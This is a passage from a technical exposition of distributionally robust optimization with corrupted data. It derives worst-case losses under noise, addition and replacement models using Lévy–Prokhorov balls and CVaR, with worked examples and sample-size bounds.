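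The proof builds the intermediate distribution from the best coupling. Probability mass that needs to move at most ε moves to its destination in the first step, and the rest stays in place until the second. Because a shift has the same length in both directions, the same result holds starting from the other distribution. The replacement can therefore come before the noise without changing the set.

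Both steps can produce values that never occur in the starting distribution. Aolaritei and colleagues contrast this with ambiguity sets based on *f-divergences*, which compare how likely each value is under two distributions. These sets can allow for values being more or less common than they seemed, but in their setting they cannot include a shift to values that had probability zero. Bennouna and Van Parys similarly note that one f-divergence, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, can be infinite between two distributions that differ only by a tiny shift. Without bounded noise, the addition model has the same limitation, because its possible clean distributions only reweight the observed points.

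### Familiar distances as special cases

With α = 0, only the local step remains. If N is the set of shifts of length at most ε, the ball contains every distribution within ε of P^c in the *type-∞ Wasserstein distance*. That distance is the smallest r for which some coupling moves no probability further than r. In the four-reading example it is 50, the length of the longest move. Minimizing the worst-case loss over this ball is adversarial training. A coupling may split a point's probability between two destinations, but this can't raise the worst-case loss, because the average of the two losses is never above the larger one.

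With N = {0}, only the global step remains, and LP_N becomes the *total variation distance*, the smallest possible probability that the two points in a pair differ. It also equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. No value in the example appears in both distributions, so their total variation distance is 1, the maximum. A change from 10 to 11 counts as much as one from 40 to 90. Total variation therefore suits data in which most readings are exact and a few are junk, but even slight noise in every reading uses up the whole budget.

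The third case gives LP_N its name. The *Lévy–Prokhorov distance* between distributions μ and ν is the smallest r such that, for every set B of data points,

ν(B) ≤ μ(B_r) + r,

where B_r contains all the points within distance r of B. No coupling appears in this definition. But a theorem of Volker Strassen from 1965 shows that the condition holds for a given r exactly when some coupling moves at most a share r of the probability further than r. So if N is the ball of radius ε and α is also ε, the distributions with LP_N at most α are those within Lévy–Prokhorov distance ε.

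Kuhn and colleagues prove this by showing that the least probability that must move further than r equals the largest value of ν(B) − μ(B_r) over all sets B. The earlier argument that no coupling could go below 0.25 was the case where B contains only the value 90.

The Lévy–Prokhorov distance uses one number as both a length and a probability, so it depends on the units. In the example the distance is 1, because for any r below 1 every reading has to move further than r. If we record the same readings in tens of units, three of the moves shrink to 0.1 and the fourth to 5, and the distance falls to 0.25. With damaged data there is rarely a reason to tie the size of the noise to the frequency of junk, so Bennouna and Van Parys choose N and α separately.

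### Wasserstein balls limit the average shift

Much of the work on DRO instead uses the *type-1 Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance that probability mass must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. In the example it is (1 + 1 + 1 + 50)/4 = 13.25. A ball of radius ε in this distance limits the average shift but sets no separate limit on the shift of any one point. The noise set that Xu, Caramanis and Mannor matched to the support vector machine similarly limits the sum of the shift lengths.

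Such a budget fits poorly when small errors are common and large ones are rare. For the 20 monitors, the radius has to be 2 to allow for noise of 2 units in every reading, but that also allows one reading to be off by 40 while the others are exact. To allow for one clogged monitor that reads 10 when the true level is 500, the radius has to be 490/20 = 24.5. The same ball also contains distributions in which every reading is wrong by 24.5 units, more than twice what most of the monitors show. Under LP_N, a budget of 5% covers the clogged monitor however wrong it is, and the limit on the other readings stays at 2 units.

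Bennouna and Van Parys cite a result that links the type-1 Wasserstein ball exactly to average noise. If the set of possible data points is convex and the loss is concave in the data, the worst case over a ball of radius ε equals the worst case over all shifts of the sample whose average length is at most ε. The result doesn't cover squared loss, which is convex in the data, so the adversary can gain by splitting a point and moving only part of its probability. Moving a share δ of the probability by a distance ε/δ uses the whole budget, however small δ is, and increases the squared loss by roughly δ · (ε/δ)² = ε²/δ. If the data are unbounded, the worst case is therefore infinite for every positive radius.

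Higher types of Wasserstein distance penalize long moves more heavily by raising each distance to a power p before averaging. Kuhn and colleagues explain that as p grows, the longest move increasingly determines the result, until at p = ∞ the amount of probability making that move no longer matters. A type-∞ ball can therefore limit ordinary noise tightly, but a junk reading, however rare, forces the radius to be at least as large as that reading's error.

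## Reducing the worst case to a sum of sorted losses

The ambiguity sets of the three corruption models contain infinitely many distributions, so a learner can't find the worst one by trying them all. But for a fixed model, the worst case depends only on the ordinary and inflated losses at the n observed points and the maximum loss M.

We write ℓᵢ for the loss at point i, ℓᵢ^N for the inflated loss there, and k = αn for the number of points that may be affected. We assume k is a whole number, because otherwise the cutoff would include only a fraction of one point, as in the earlier CVaR example with 2.4 points.

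Suppose a model has these losses at five points:

| Point | Loss | Inflated loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The mean loss, which ERM minimises, is 0.40. The mean inflated loss, which adversarial training minimises, is 0.62. Let M = 3 and k = 1, so that α = 0.2.

### Partial noise

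Each observed point holds probability 1/n. Let wᵢ be the part of it that the adversary shifts within the noise set. The shifted part has a loss of at most ℓᵢ^N, and the rest has loss ℓᵢ, so the expected loss is at most

mean loss + w₁(ℓ₁^N − ℓ₁) + … + wₙ(ℓₙ^N − ℓₙ).

Each wᵢ lies between 0 and 1/n, and together they add up to at most α. This is like filling a knapsack of limited size with goods that one can cut to any length. The best strategy is to take the goods with the highest value per unit first, which here means spending 1/n on each of the k largest gaps. The adversary can achieve this by moving those k points to the worst places within reach. The worst case is therefore

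(1/n) · [ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ + the k largest gaps ℓᵢ^N − ℓᵢ].

In the example, point four has the largest gap, 0.5, so the worst case is 0.40 + 0.5/5 = 0.50. Point five has the highest loss, but inflating it instead would give only 0.42. So under partial noise we have to sort the gaps, because sorting the ordinary or the inflated losses would not give the right order.

### Addition

Deleting the junk and rescaling the rest multiplies probabilities by 1/(1−α), so the weight qᵢ that comes from point i can't exceed 1/((1−α)n) = 1/(n−k), the same cap as in the earlier description of CVaR. Wherever the noise came from, that weight has a loss of at most ℓᵢ^N. The expected loss is therefore at most

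q₁ℓ₁^N + … + qₙℓₙ^N.

The weights add up to 1, so this sum is largest when the n−k points with the highest inflated losses all have the maximum weight. Deleting the other k points and moving the remaining ones to their worst places achieves it. The worst case is

the mean of the n−k largest inflated losses,

which is the CVaR of the inflated loss at level α. In the example it is (0.5 + 0.5 + 1.0 + 0.9)/4 = 0.725. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use the same knapsack argument for points of unequal probability, without bounded noise.

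The losses have to be inflated before they are sorted. Point five has a higher ordinary loss than point four, but point four has the higher inflated loss. With k = 1 this makes no difference, because point one is lowest in both orders. With k = 4, only one point remains, and the correct value is 1.0, from point four. Sorting by ordinary loss would keep point five instead and give 0.9. Choosing the wrong points can only lower the result, since no other choice of n−k points has a larger total than the n−k largest, and a result that is too low can break the guarantee.

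### Replacement

Let s₁ ≤ s₂ ≤ … ≤ sₙ be the inflated losses in increasing order. Under replacement, the worst case is

(1/n) · [sₖ₊₁ + … + sₙ + kM] = (1−α) · CVaR + αM,

where the CVaR is again that of the inflated loss at level α. This is Theorem 2.4 of Bennouna and Van Parys. For a finite sample, a short proof is enough.

We first show that some distribution in the ball reaches this value. To construct it, we move the k points with the lowest inflated losses to a point where the model's loss is M, and we move every other point to the highest-loss position that noise allows. Only those k points can leave the noise set, and their total probability is k/n = α, so the new distribution is within LP_N distance α of the observed one. Its expected loss is the value in the formula.

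Now let Q be any distribution in the ball, and take a coupling of the observed distribution and Q that puts at most α of the probability on shifts outside the noise set. Let vᵢ be the probability that starts at point i and moves outside the noise set. That part has a loss of at most M, and the remaining 1/n − vᵢ has a loss of at most ℓᵢ^N. The expected loss under Q is therefore at most

mean inflated loss + v₁(M − ℓ₁^N) + … + vₙ(M − ℓₙ^N).

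This is another knapsack problem. No inflated loss exceeds M, so the adversary never gains by leaving budget unused, and the gain per unit is largest where the inflated loss is lowest. The adversary therefore reaches the maximum by using 1/n of budget on each of the k points with the lowest inflated losses, which gives the formula again. If no coupling attains the minimum in the definition of LP_N, the same argument works with couplings that come arbitrarily close to it.

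In the example, the worst distribution puts a fifth of the probability at a point with loss 3 and a fifth at the worst place near each of points two to five. Its expected loss is (0.5 + 0.5 + 1.0 + 0.9 + 3)/5 = 1.18.

As Chen and colleagues point out for the case without bounded noise, the formula combines the effects of adding probability and deleting it. In the example, if the adversary had to take its fifth of the probability equally from all five points, the result would be 0.8 × 0.62 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.096. Taking it all from the easiest point instead raises this to 1.18.

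In one sentence about the case without bounded noise, Kuhn and colleagues mistakenly say that high-loss outcomes move to the maximum. Their proof correctly moves the low-loss outcomes. In the example, moving point one to the maximum adds (3 − 0.2)/5 = 0.56 to the mean inflated loss, while moving point four would add only (3 − 1.0)/5 = 0.40.

Bennouna and Van Parys also prove the formula for continuous observed distributions. The cut-off is then the α-quantile of the inflated loss, and all probability below it moves to the maximum. If there is positive probability exactly at the cut-off, a coin toss determines how much of it moves too.

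The proofs assume that the maxima exist. Kuhn and colleagues ensure this by requiring the set of possible data points to be closed and bounded and the loss to be upper semicontinuous, meaning it can't suddenly drop at a single point. An error count meets this condition if it treats a point exactly on the decision boundary as an error.

### What earlier work had

In *Ambiguous chance constrained problems and robust optimization*, Erdoğan and Iyengar (2006) had already used Lévy–Prokhorov balls, but to study decisions that must satisfy a constraint with at least a given probability under every distribution in the ball. They approximated this problem by drawing samples from the distribution at the centre of the ball and imposing a robust version of the constraint around each sample. Bennouna and Van Parys therefore believe that their exact formula is new even for the ordinary Lévy–Prokhorov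 distance.

For a given decision and an empirical distribution at the centre, the formula gives the exact worst-case probability of breaking the constraint. Let the loss be 1 if the decision breaks the constraint and 0 otherwise. The worst-case probability is then the share of samples that have a violation within reach of the noise, plus α, up to a maximum of 1. If 3% of the samples have a violation within reach and α is 2%, the worst-case probability is 5%.

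### A formula without sorting

Multiplying Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR by 1−α gives

(1−α) · CVaR = minimum over t of { (1−α)t + E[max(ℓ^N − t, 0)] },

where the expectation is over the observed points. When t rises slightly, the first term grows at the rate 1−α, and the second shrinks at a rate equal to the share of inflated losses above t. The minimum is where the two rates balance, so the best t separates the lowest share α of the losses from the rest.

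With α = 0.2 and t = 0.5, the first term in the example is 0.4. Only the inflated losses 1.0 and 0.9 exceed t, so the second term is (0.5 + 0.4)/5 = 0.18. Their sum is 0.58, and adding αM = 0.6 gives 1.18 again. Any t from 0.2 to 0.5 gives the same result, while t = 0.7 gives 1.26.

Kuhn and colleagues reach this formula through duality, and their argument also gives t a meaning. Suppose the adversary has to pay a price λ for each unit of probability that it moves beyond the noise set. At each point it can either stay within reach and get ℓᵢ^N, or pay and get M − λ. It picks the larger. An adversary with budget α pays at most αλ in total, so if we add that amount back,

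αλ + E[max(ℓ^N, M − λ)]

is at least the worst-case expected loss for every λ ≥ 0. Substituting t = M − λ turns this into αM + (1−α)t + E[max(ℓ^N − t, 0)]. The cut-off t is therefore the inflated loss at which the adversary is indifferent between replacing a point and leaving it within reach.

In training, this form lets the learner minimise over θ and t together instead of solving a separate maximisation over distributions for every θ. The guarantee also holds without the best t, since any other value only raises the bound.

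Partial noise has a similar form. Here the adversary pays a price t for each unit of probability it shifts at all, and the worst case is

minimum over t ≥ 0 of { αt + E[max(ℓ, ℓ^N − t)] }.

With t = 0.3, the five maxima are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8. Their mean is 0.44, and adding 0.2 × 0.3 gives 0.50, as before.

### When the objective is convex

All three worst cases are convex in θ if the loss at each fixed data point is convex in θ, because a maximum of convex functions is convex. The inflated loss is a maximum of losses over shifts, and M is a maximum over all possible data points. The sum of the n−k largest inflated losses is the maximum, over every choice of n−k points, of the sum of their inflated losses. Convexity makes these objectives much easier to minimise, because every local minimum is also a global one.

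The worst case is also convex under partial noise, even though the gap ℓ^N − ℓ is a difference of convex functions and may not be convex itself. We can write this worst case as the maximum, over all choices of k points, of a sum in which the chosen points contribute their inflated losses and the others their ordinary losses. Each of these sums is convex, so their maximum is too.

In practice, it is enough for the loss to be convex in the prediction and the model to be linear in its parameters. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) gives the same condition for objectives that reweight the training points. Linear regression with absolute or squared loss and linear classification with hinge loss meet this condition, but neural networks generally don't.

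Computing the inflated loss requires a search over the data, so convexity in θ does not help. Bennouna and Van Parys say that their objective is no harder to compute than the adversarial training objective if the learner can evaluate the inflated loss. But the learner also has to find M, which means searching all possible data points rather than a small neighbourhood of each observed one. This search is easy for a linear model, but for a neural network it can be harder than any of the local searches, unless M is known in advance.

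### What one more affected point costs

Raising k from 0 to 5 in the example gives these worst cases:

| Affected points | Partial noise | Addition | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.725 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 1.68 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 2.18 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 2.60 |
| 5 | 0.62 | – | 3.00 |

Under replacement, one more affected point changes the smallest inflated loss still in the sum into M, so it costs

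(M − sₖ₊₁)/n.

The first replacement raises the worst-case loss by (3 − 0.2)/5 = 0.56, and the last raises it by (3 − 1.0)/5 = 0.40. If M is much larger than the usual losses, every replacement adds close to M/n, and the budget affects the worst-case loss far more than the model's behavior at the observed points does. Under partial noise, one more affected point adds the next-largest gap divided by n, so the worst-case loss cannot exceed the mean inflated loss.

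Under addition, one more junk point raises the worst case by the difference between the current average and the smallest loss in it, divided by n−k−1. For the first point, the increase is (0.62 − 0.2)/4 = 0.105. M does not appear in this formula, and the worst case can never exceed the highest inflated loss. The last entry in that column is empty because if all five points are junk, the data give no information about the clean distribution.

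Gotoh and colleagues study how fast the worst case rises as an ambiguity set begins to grow. They call this rate the *worst-case sensitivity*. For small budgets, DRO approximately minimises the mean loss plus a multiple of this sensitivity. For the set that leads to CVaR, the sensitivity is the mean loss minus the lowest loss. They point out that this measures only the spread of losses below the mean.

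With a small α, CVaR may barely guard against rare large losses, although it is known for doing so. Suppose one model has inflated losses 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3, and another has 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6. Both have mean 2. With k = 1, both have a worst case of 9/4 = 2.25 under addition, although the second model's largest loss is twice the first's. Their worst cases differ only at larger budgets, reaching 3 and 6 with k = 4.

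For total variation, Gotoh and colleagues find that the sensitivity is proportional to the highest loss minus the lowest. They consider only distributions that reweight the observed values, so their highest loss is the highest in the sample rather than M. In the five-point example without noise, replacing one point gives (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.8 + 3)/5 = 0.98 if the true point can be anywhere. If it has to coincide with an observed point, the 3 becomes 0.8 and the result falls to 0.54. Kuhn and colleagues discuss both versions. A learner needs the version that allows any point if the data may have lost points unlike any in the sample.

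### The maximum loss

M is the same for every model if, for example, the loss has a cap that every model reaches at some possible data point. The term αM is then a constant and has no effect on training. Addition and replacement select the same model in this case, since their objectives differ only by the constant and the factor 1−α, but the predicted losses for that model differ.

If M varies between models, addition and replacement can favour different models. Suppose α = 0.2. Model A has the losses above, with a CVaR of 0.725 and M = 3, and model B has a CVaR of 0.875 and M = 2. Addition favours A. Under replacement, the worst case is 1.18 for A and 0.8 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.10 for B, so training selects B.

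For linear regression with absolute loss, M acts as another norm penalty. If the inputs can be any vector of length at most R, and the targets any number between −B and B, the largest possible error is R‖θ‖ + B. Noise of length at most ε in the inputs adds ε‖θ‖ to every loss, as before, so the objective under replacement is

(1−α) · CVaR of |θ·x − y| + [(1−α)ε + αR] · ‖θ‖ + αB.

Near the edge of the possible inputs, this may be slightly too high, because some of the shifts it allows would move inputs outside the set. With ε = 0.2, α = 0.05 and R = 10, bounded noise contributes 0.19 to the strength of the penalty and replacement contributes 0.5, so the learner's assumption about the range of the inputs matters more here than the assumption about noise.

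With squared loss, M can dominate training. In the example of the 20 air monitors, 18 read 10 and two read 50, with noise of up to 2 units and true levels between 0 and 500. If the model predicts a single number c for every site, ERM with squared loss selects the mean, 14. Under addition with a 5% budget, the best prediction is about 12.6. Under replacement it is 34.8, although at least 17 of the 20 sites have true levels of 12 or less.

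This is because one site might really be at 500, where the squared loss is (500 − c)². With squared loss, a point's pull on the prediction is proportional to its distance from the prediction, so a single imagined site at 500 outweighs many real ones. With absolute loss, every point has the same pull, and ERM, addition and replacement all select c = 10. The loss function and the assumed range of the data can therefore affect the result more than the size of the budget does.

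A large M may make the predicted loss useless even when training selects a sensible model. At c = 14, the monitors' mean squared loss is 144, but replacing one site adds about 486²/20, or 11,800. With an unbounded loss and a positive budget, the worst case is infinite for every model, so the objective can't be used to compare models.

Chen and colleagues propose a way around this when the training data are clean. They use part of the data to choose the shape of a bounded region, such as a box or an ellipsoid, and another part to choose its size. The method guarantees, with confidence 1−δ, that the region contains at least 1−γ of the clean distribution. Their objective confines the contamination to this region, where the largest loss is finite. A separate condition on the moments limits how much the rest of the distribution can add.

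The guarantee needs a fair amount of data. If m points are available for choosing the region's size, γ must be at least √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)). With 1,000 points and 95% confidence, that is about 4.3%, so the method can't certify that a region contains 99% of the distribution. If the training data are already damaged, the damaged points may also distort the region. In that case, physical limits or a sensor's specified range may be a better source for the bound.

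### Why the budget hardly affects the ranking of classifiers

The *0–1 loss* of a classifier is 1 if it gets a point wrong and 0 if it gets it right, so the mean is the error rate. Let e₀ be the share of observed points that a classifier gets wrong, and let e be the share that it gets wrong after the worst shift within the noise set. If every classifier is wrong at some possible data point, then M = 1, and the three worst cases become

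- e₀ + α or e, whichever is smaller, under partial noise;
- e/(1−α), up to a maximum of 1, under addition;
- e + α, up to a maximum of 1, under replacement.

Under addition and replacement, a classifier with a lower e has a lower worst case for every α, until the worst case reaches 1. The budget changes the predicted error but not which classifier is best. The noise set can still change the ranking, because e depends on it.

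Hu and colleagues prove a similar result for ambiguity sets based on f-divergences. With only two possible losses, the adversary can only move probability from correctly classified points to misclassified ones, so the worst-case error depends only on the ordinary error rate. Choosing a setting such as the strength of regularisation by worst-case error therefore gives the same result as choosing it by ordinary error rate.

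With partial noise, by contrast, the budget can change how classifiers rank, because it determines how many points can be noisy. Suppose classifier A has e₀ = 10% and e = 30%, while B has e₀ = 15% and e = 18%. With a budget of 2%, the worst cases are 12% for A and 17% for B. With a budget of 20%, they are 30% for A and 18% for B.

People rarely train on the 0–1 loss, because it is hard to optimise. They use a substitute such as the hinge loss, and then α can affect the result. Hu and colleagues show that for models with a single real-valued output, a solution of the reweighted problem also solves ordinary training with a *steeper* loss, which gives relatively more weight to points with high losses. They conclude that this does more harm than good in classification, because it makes training more sensitive to outliers without making the classifier's error rate more robust.

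For CVaR, the formula with t shows what the steeper loss is. Once t has its best value, training on θ amounts to minimising the mean of max(ℓ^N − t, 0). With hinge loss and noise of length at most ε in the inputs, this is

max(1 − t − margin + ε‖θ‖, 0),

so for t below 1 the budget merely lowers the margin that the model has to reach from 1 to 1 − t, before the allowance for noise.

Under addition, the budget often has no effect on the trained model. If at least a share α of the points have an inflated hinge loss of zero, leaving out the k smallest losses removes only zeros, and (1−α) · CVaR equals the mean inflated loss. If adversarial training produces a model that meets this condition with a little margin to spare at those points, the two objectives also agree for all nearby models. Since both objectives are convex, the same model minimises both. A budget of 5% under addition therefore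 has no effect on a linear classifier that gets 5% of the points right by a comfortable margin. Under replacement, the budget still affects the objective through M, which is 1 + R‖θ‖ + |b| for inputs of length at most R.

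## When the empirical objective agrees with the population objective

The worst-case formulas hold for any observed distribution, but a learner can only apply them to n sample points. The result can be misleading for three reasons. Corrupting whole sample points may do less harm than corrupting a distribution. The worst-case loss for the sample may differ from the worst-case loss for P^c, the distribution the sample comes from. A model with a low worst-case loss on the sample may still have a higher expected loss on the clean distribution.

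### Budgets that fall between whole points

An adversary who damages a sample can only move whole points, while one who damages the empirical distribution can also split a point, leaving part of its probability in place and moving the rest. Bennouna and Van Parys prove that under replacement, splitting points does not help the adversary if αn is a whole number. The worst distribution constructed earlier then consists of n points with weight 1/n each, so the adversary can reach it by shifting every sample point within the noise set and moving αn of them anywhere.

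If αn is not a whole number, the two values differ. In the five-point example with M = 3, a budget of 0.3 amounts to one and a half points. The worst distribution replaces all of the point with inflated loss 0.2 and half of a point with inflated loss 0.5, which gives

(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.9 + 1.0 + 1.5 × 3)/5 = 1.43.

An adversary that must replace whole points can replace only one, and reaches 1.18. The differences are smaller for partial noise (0.53 against 0.50) and for addition (0.757 against 0.725).

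Under replacement, the difference is always less than M/n, because it is only part of what one more affected point would add to the worst-case loss. This is negligible in most large samples, but not in small ones with a large M. For the 20 air monitors and a prediction of 14, a 7% budget covers 1.4 monitors, and the extra 0.4 of a monitor adds about 4,700 to the worst-case squared loss.

A learner who knows that at most a fraction α of the sample points are bad can round αn down. If α is instead the probability that each point is bad, rounding down is not safe, because more than αn points may be bad. The ball depends only on the empirical distribution, not on n. Bennouna and Van Parys use this fact in a later proof, where they list every data point several times. If we list each of the five points twice, the empirical distribution stays the same, a budget of 0.3 becomes three whole points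 out of ten, and the adversary reaches 1.43 without splitting any point.

### Convergence for a single model

Take one model, and let L be its inflated loss at a random point from P^c. If L lies between 0 and M, then

(1−α) · CVaR = ∫ min(1−α, Pr(L > t)) dt, with t running from 0 to M.

The expected value of a non-negative quantity L is the area under the curve Pr(L > t). Keeping only the worst 1−α share of the losses caps the height of that curve at 1−α. In the five-point example with α = 0.2, the capped curve has height 0.8 up to t = 0.5, then 0.4 up to t = 0.9, and 0.2 up to t = 1.0. The area is 0.40 + 0.16 + 0.02 = 0.58, as before.

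For a sample, the observed share of losses above t takes the place of the probability. Capping two numbers at the same height can't push them further apart. So if the observed share is within ε of the true probability at every t, the two areas differ by at most εM. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality guarantees this for n independent points, with probability at least 1−δ, when ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). The error in (1−α) · CVaR is therefore at most

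M · √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

With 10,000 points and δ = 0.05, this bound is about 0.014M. The term αM adds no error if the learner knows M, so the same bound covers the whole objective under replacement. Under addition we divide the bound by 1−α, which makes little difference when α is small. In finance, people often average only the worst 5% of losses, so 1−α is 0.05 and the division multiplies the bound by 20.

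Hoeffding's inequality, the standard bound for averages of bounded quantities, gives exactly the same figure for the ordinary mean. By this measure, estimating the worst case takes no more data than estimating the average loss. The worst-case bound also holds for all values of α at once, so a learner can compare several budgets on the same sample without a correction.

But an error proportional to M can be large. If there were 10,000 monitors instead of 20 and the model still predicted 14, M would be 486², or about 236,000. The bound would then be about 3,200, compared with a mean squared loss of 144.

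The points must also be independent, and successive hourly readings from one sensor are not. Mulumudi and colleagues study sequences in which the dependence between points decays exponentially with the time separating them. They find that n such points are worth n/ln n independent ones, up to a constant factor, so 10,000 readings might be worth about 1,100.

### Losses without an upper limit

The addition model can give a finite worst case even if the loss has no maximum, but the bound above is then uninformative. Instead of a maximum loss, Mulumudi and colleagues assume a limit on the mean of L^(1+λ), for some λ between 0 and 1. The error then falls in proportion to n^(−λ/(1+λ)), apart from logarithmic factors, and they prove that no method can do better in general. With λ = 1 (finite variance), this is the usual 1/√n rate. With λ = 0.5, the error is proportional to 1/∛n, so halving it takes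 eight times as much data.

The paper's bound for a single model is too optimistic about rare large losses. Suppose the loss is 600 with probability 1 in 360,000 and otherwise zero, so that its mean square is 1. Because all the other losses are zero, (1−α) · CVaR equals the mean. Under the bound, the sample mean of 10,000 points is at most 0.055 too high, except with probability 0.1%. But the sample includes a loss of 600 with probability 2.7%, and its mean is then at least 0.06, although the expected loss is below 0.002. The truncated version avoids this by capping losses, in this example at 100, so one large loss would add only 0.01 to the sample mean.

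One extreme point can also change which model looks better. Mulumudi and colleagues construct two models, one strictly better, for which adding or removing a single observation reverses the empirical ranking with probability at least of order n^(−λ)/(ln n)². They present this as a weakness of CVaR, but a rare huge loss can reverse a comparison of mean losses in the same way.

### Why the sample value is too low on average

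The sample mean of the losses is correct on average, but the sample CVaR is on average at most the true value. This follows from the formula without sorting, which minimises (1−α)t + E[max(L − t, 0)] over t. For any fixed t, the sample version of this expression has the correct expected value. But each sample uses its own best t, which gives a value no higher than that sample would give at the t that is best for P^c. The average over samples is therefore no higher than the true minimum. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, since a minimum of averages is a concave function of the distribution.

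Suppose L is 0 or 1 with equal probability and α = 0.5. The worst half of the distribution is all ones, so the CVaR is 1. In a sample of two points, the CVaR is the larger of the two losses. This is 0 with probability one quarter and 1 otherwise, so the average sample CVaR is only 0.75.

In large samples this bias is usually much smaller than the random error. Mulumudi and colleagues split the error of the sample CVaR into the error of an ordinary average, taken with the correct cut-off, and a remainder from estimating the cut-off. The ordinary average has no bias. If the losses are spread fairly evenly around the cut-off, the remainder is of order (ln n)/n, compared with 1/√n for the random error, because the expression minimized over t is nearly flat at its minimum, so a small error in t changes its value very little. If few losses lie near the cut-off, the cut-off is harder to estimate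 and the remainder shrinks more slowly.

Training minimises over θ as well as t, which adds a second bias of the same kind, the optimizer's curse. On average, the predicted worst case is therefore too low for the model that training selects.

### Convergence over many models at once

The error bound of 0.014M applies to a model chosen before anyone looks at the data. To cover m models at once, we can allow each a failure probability of δ/m. With a million models and 10,000 points, the bound rises to 0.030M.

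A finite grid of models can approximate the infinite set of models with continuous parameters. Suppose every model has a neighbour on the grid whose loss differs from its own by at most ε at every possible data point. Then the error for any model is at most 2ε plus the error bound for the grid. The smallest number of models that such a grid can contain is called a *covering number*.

For linear regression with absolute loss, inputs of length at most R and a d-dimensional parameter vector of length at most S, a grid of (1 + 2RS/ε)^d models is enough. With ten parameters, RS = M, ε = 0.01M and 10,000 points, the total error bound is about 0.073M. With a million parameters and the same data, it is more than 16M. That bound is useless because the error can't exceed M.

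Searching for the worst shift does not make this harder. If two models' losses differ by at most ε everywhere, so do their inflated losses, because both maxima range over the same points. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, use this property to study adversarial training and several related methods. Assuming that the loss is bounded and can't change faster than some fixed rate as the inputs move, they prove that the lowest worst-case loss on the sample approaches the lowest for the population, and that the model trained on the sample comes close to the best possible population value.

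Birrell and Shen's error bound for the trained model includes a term that depends on the covering number and falls as 1/√n, and another that accounts for chance. With losses between 0 and 1, 10,000 points and 95% confidence, the chance term is about 0.024. The bound also includes the full optimisation error, so stopping training 0.1 above the minimum adds 0.1. The bound does not depend on the size of the ambiguity set. Birrell and Shen point out that some earlier bounds for Wasserstein balls grew as the radius shrank, and that others did not approach zero as n grew.

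The theorem also covers one version of the replacement model. Setting the transport cost to 0 within the noise ball and 1 beyond it satisfies the theorem's conditions if the inputs are bounded, the targets are exact and replacement affects only inputs. Another theorem adds reweighting of the data points, but it doesn't apply to CVaR. It requires reweighting that can raise a point's weight without limit as its loss grows, and CVaR caps each point's weight.

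### What more data cannot remove

All these results compare the sample with the observed distribution. They don't imply that the worst case approaches the expected loss on the clean distribution, and in general it doesn't. For the linear model with θ = (3, 4) and noise of length up to 0.2, the inflated absolute loss exceeds the ordinary loss by 1 at every point. If the data happen to be exact, the predicted loss is still 1 too high, even with a million points.

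In *Principled Learning Method for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization with Local Perturbations*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2020) examine training data in which every point has moved by at most β. If the loss changes by at most K per unit of distance, moving the points changes their average loss by at most Kβ, for any number of points n. But in their bounds on the trained model's loss, the movement adds an error of order β · ln n, so the bounds approach zero only if β shrinks faster than 1/ln n as n grows.

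That condition is realistic when the learner shifts the data points itself. One of the paper's examples is *Mixup*, which replaces each training example with a weighted average of itself and another example. The learner can reduce β by giving the original example more weight as the dataset grows, whereas sensor noise does not shrink with more data.

The protection can also lower accuracy on clean data, and this loss need not disappear as the training set grows. In experiments on CIFAR-10, Kwon and colleagues compared ERM with an approximation to Wasserstein DRO. With 2,500 training images, ERM classified 77.3% of clean test images correctly and the robust method 77.1%. With all 50,000, the gap widened slightly, to 94.1% against 93.1%. The robust method did better when 1% of the pixels in the test images were corrupted, with 87.4% against 84.1%.

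Junk data similarly limit how accurate an estimate can be, however large n is. Mulumudi and colleagues propose an estimator of CVaR that tolerates a fraction η of junk if the clean losses have a bounded moment. One part of its error falls as n grows, but another part, of order η^(λ/(1+λ)), does not. With λ = 1, this second part is of order √η, so cutting the junk from 4% to 1% would halve it. They prove that some error of this order is unavoidable.

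### From the sample to the clean distribution

If the worst case will exceed the clean loss anyway, a learner may be satisfied with a reliable upper bound on that loss. For a fixed model and oblivious corruption, the worst case for P^c is at least the expected loss on P, and with 10,000 points the sample value is within 0.014M of that worst case. Adding 0.014M to the sample value therefore gives an upper bound on the expected loss on P with 95% confidence.

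Adaptive corruption needs a different argument, because the corrupted points are no longer independent draws from any distribution. If the adversary replaced at most αn points of the original clean sample and all other shifts lie in the noise set, the sample objective is at least the average loss on that clean sample, for every model. Probability is needed only to bound how far the clean sample's average may fall below the expected loss, and Hoeffding's inequality again limits this to 0.014M.

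Because training selects the model, the allowance for sampling error has to cover the whole set of models it selects from. For a large neural network, the covering bound is useless. Bennouna and Van Parys therefore build protection against sampling error into the ambiguity set.

### The holistic robust objective

Their starting point is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. For distributions with finitely many outcomes,

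KL(Q ‖ P) = q₁ ln(q₁/p₁) + q₂ ln(q₂/p₂) + …

The probability that n independent draws from P have exactly the frequencies Q is at most exp(−n · KL(Q ‖ P)). For a fair coin and 60% heads, the divergence is about 0.020, so the bound for 100 tosses is 0.13, while the exact probability of 60 heads is 0.011. For 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, the bound is below two in a billion. So if we rule out every P for which KL(Q ‖ P) exceeds a radius r, where Q is the observed frequencies, the risk of ruling out the true distribution falls exponentially with rn.

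The *holistic robust objective* combines this radius with the ball from the replacement model:

maximum of E_{P′}[ℓ(θ, z)] over all Q and P′ with LP_N(P̂ₙ, Q) ≤ α and KL(Q ‖ P′) ≤ r,

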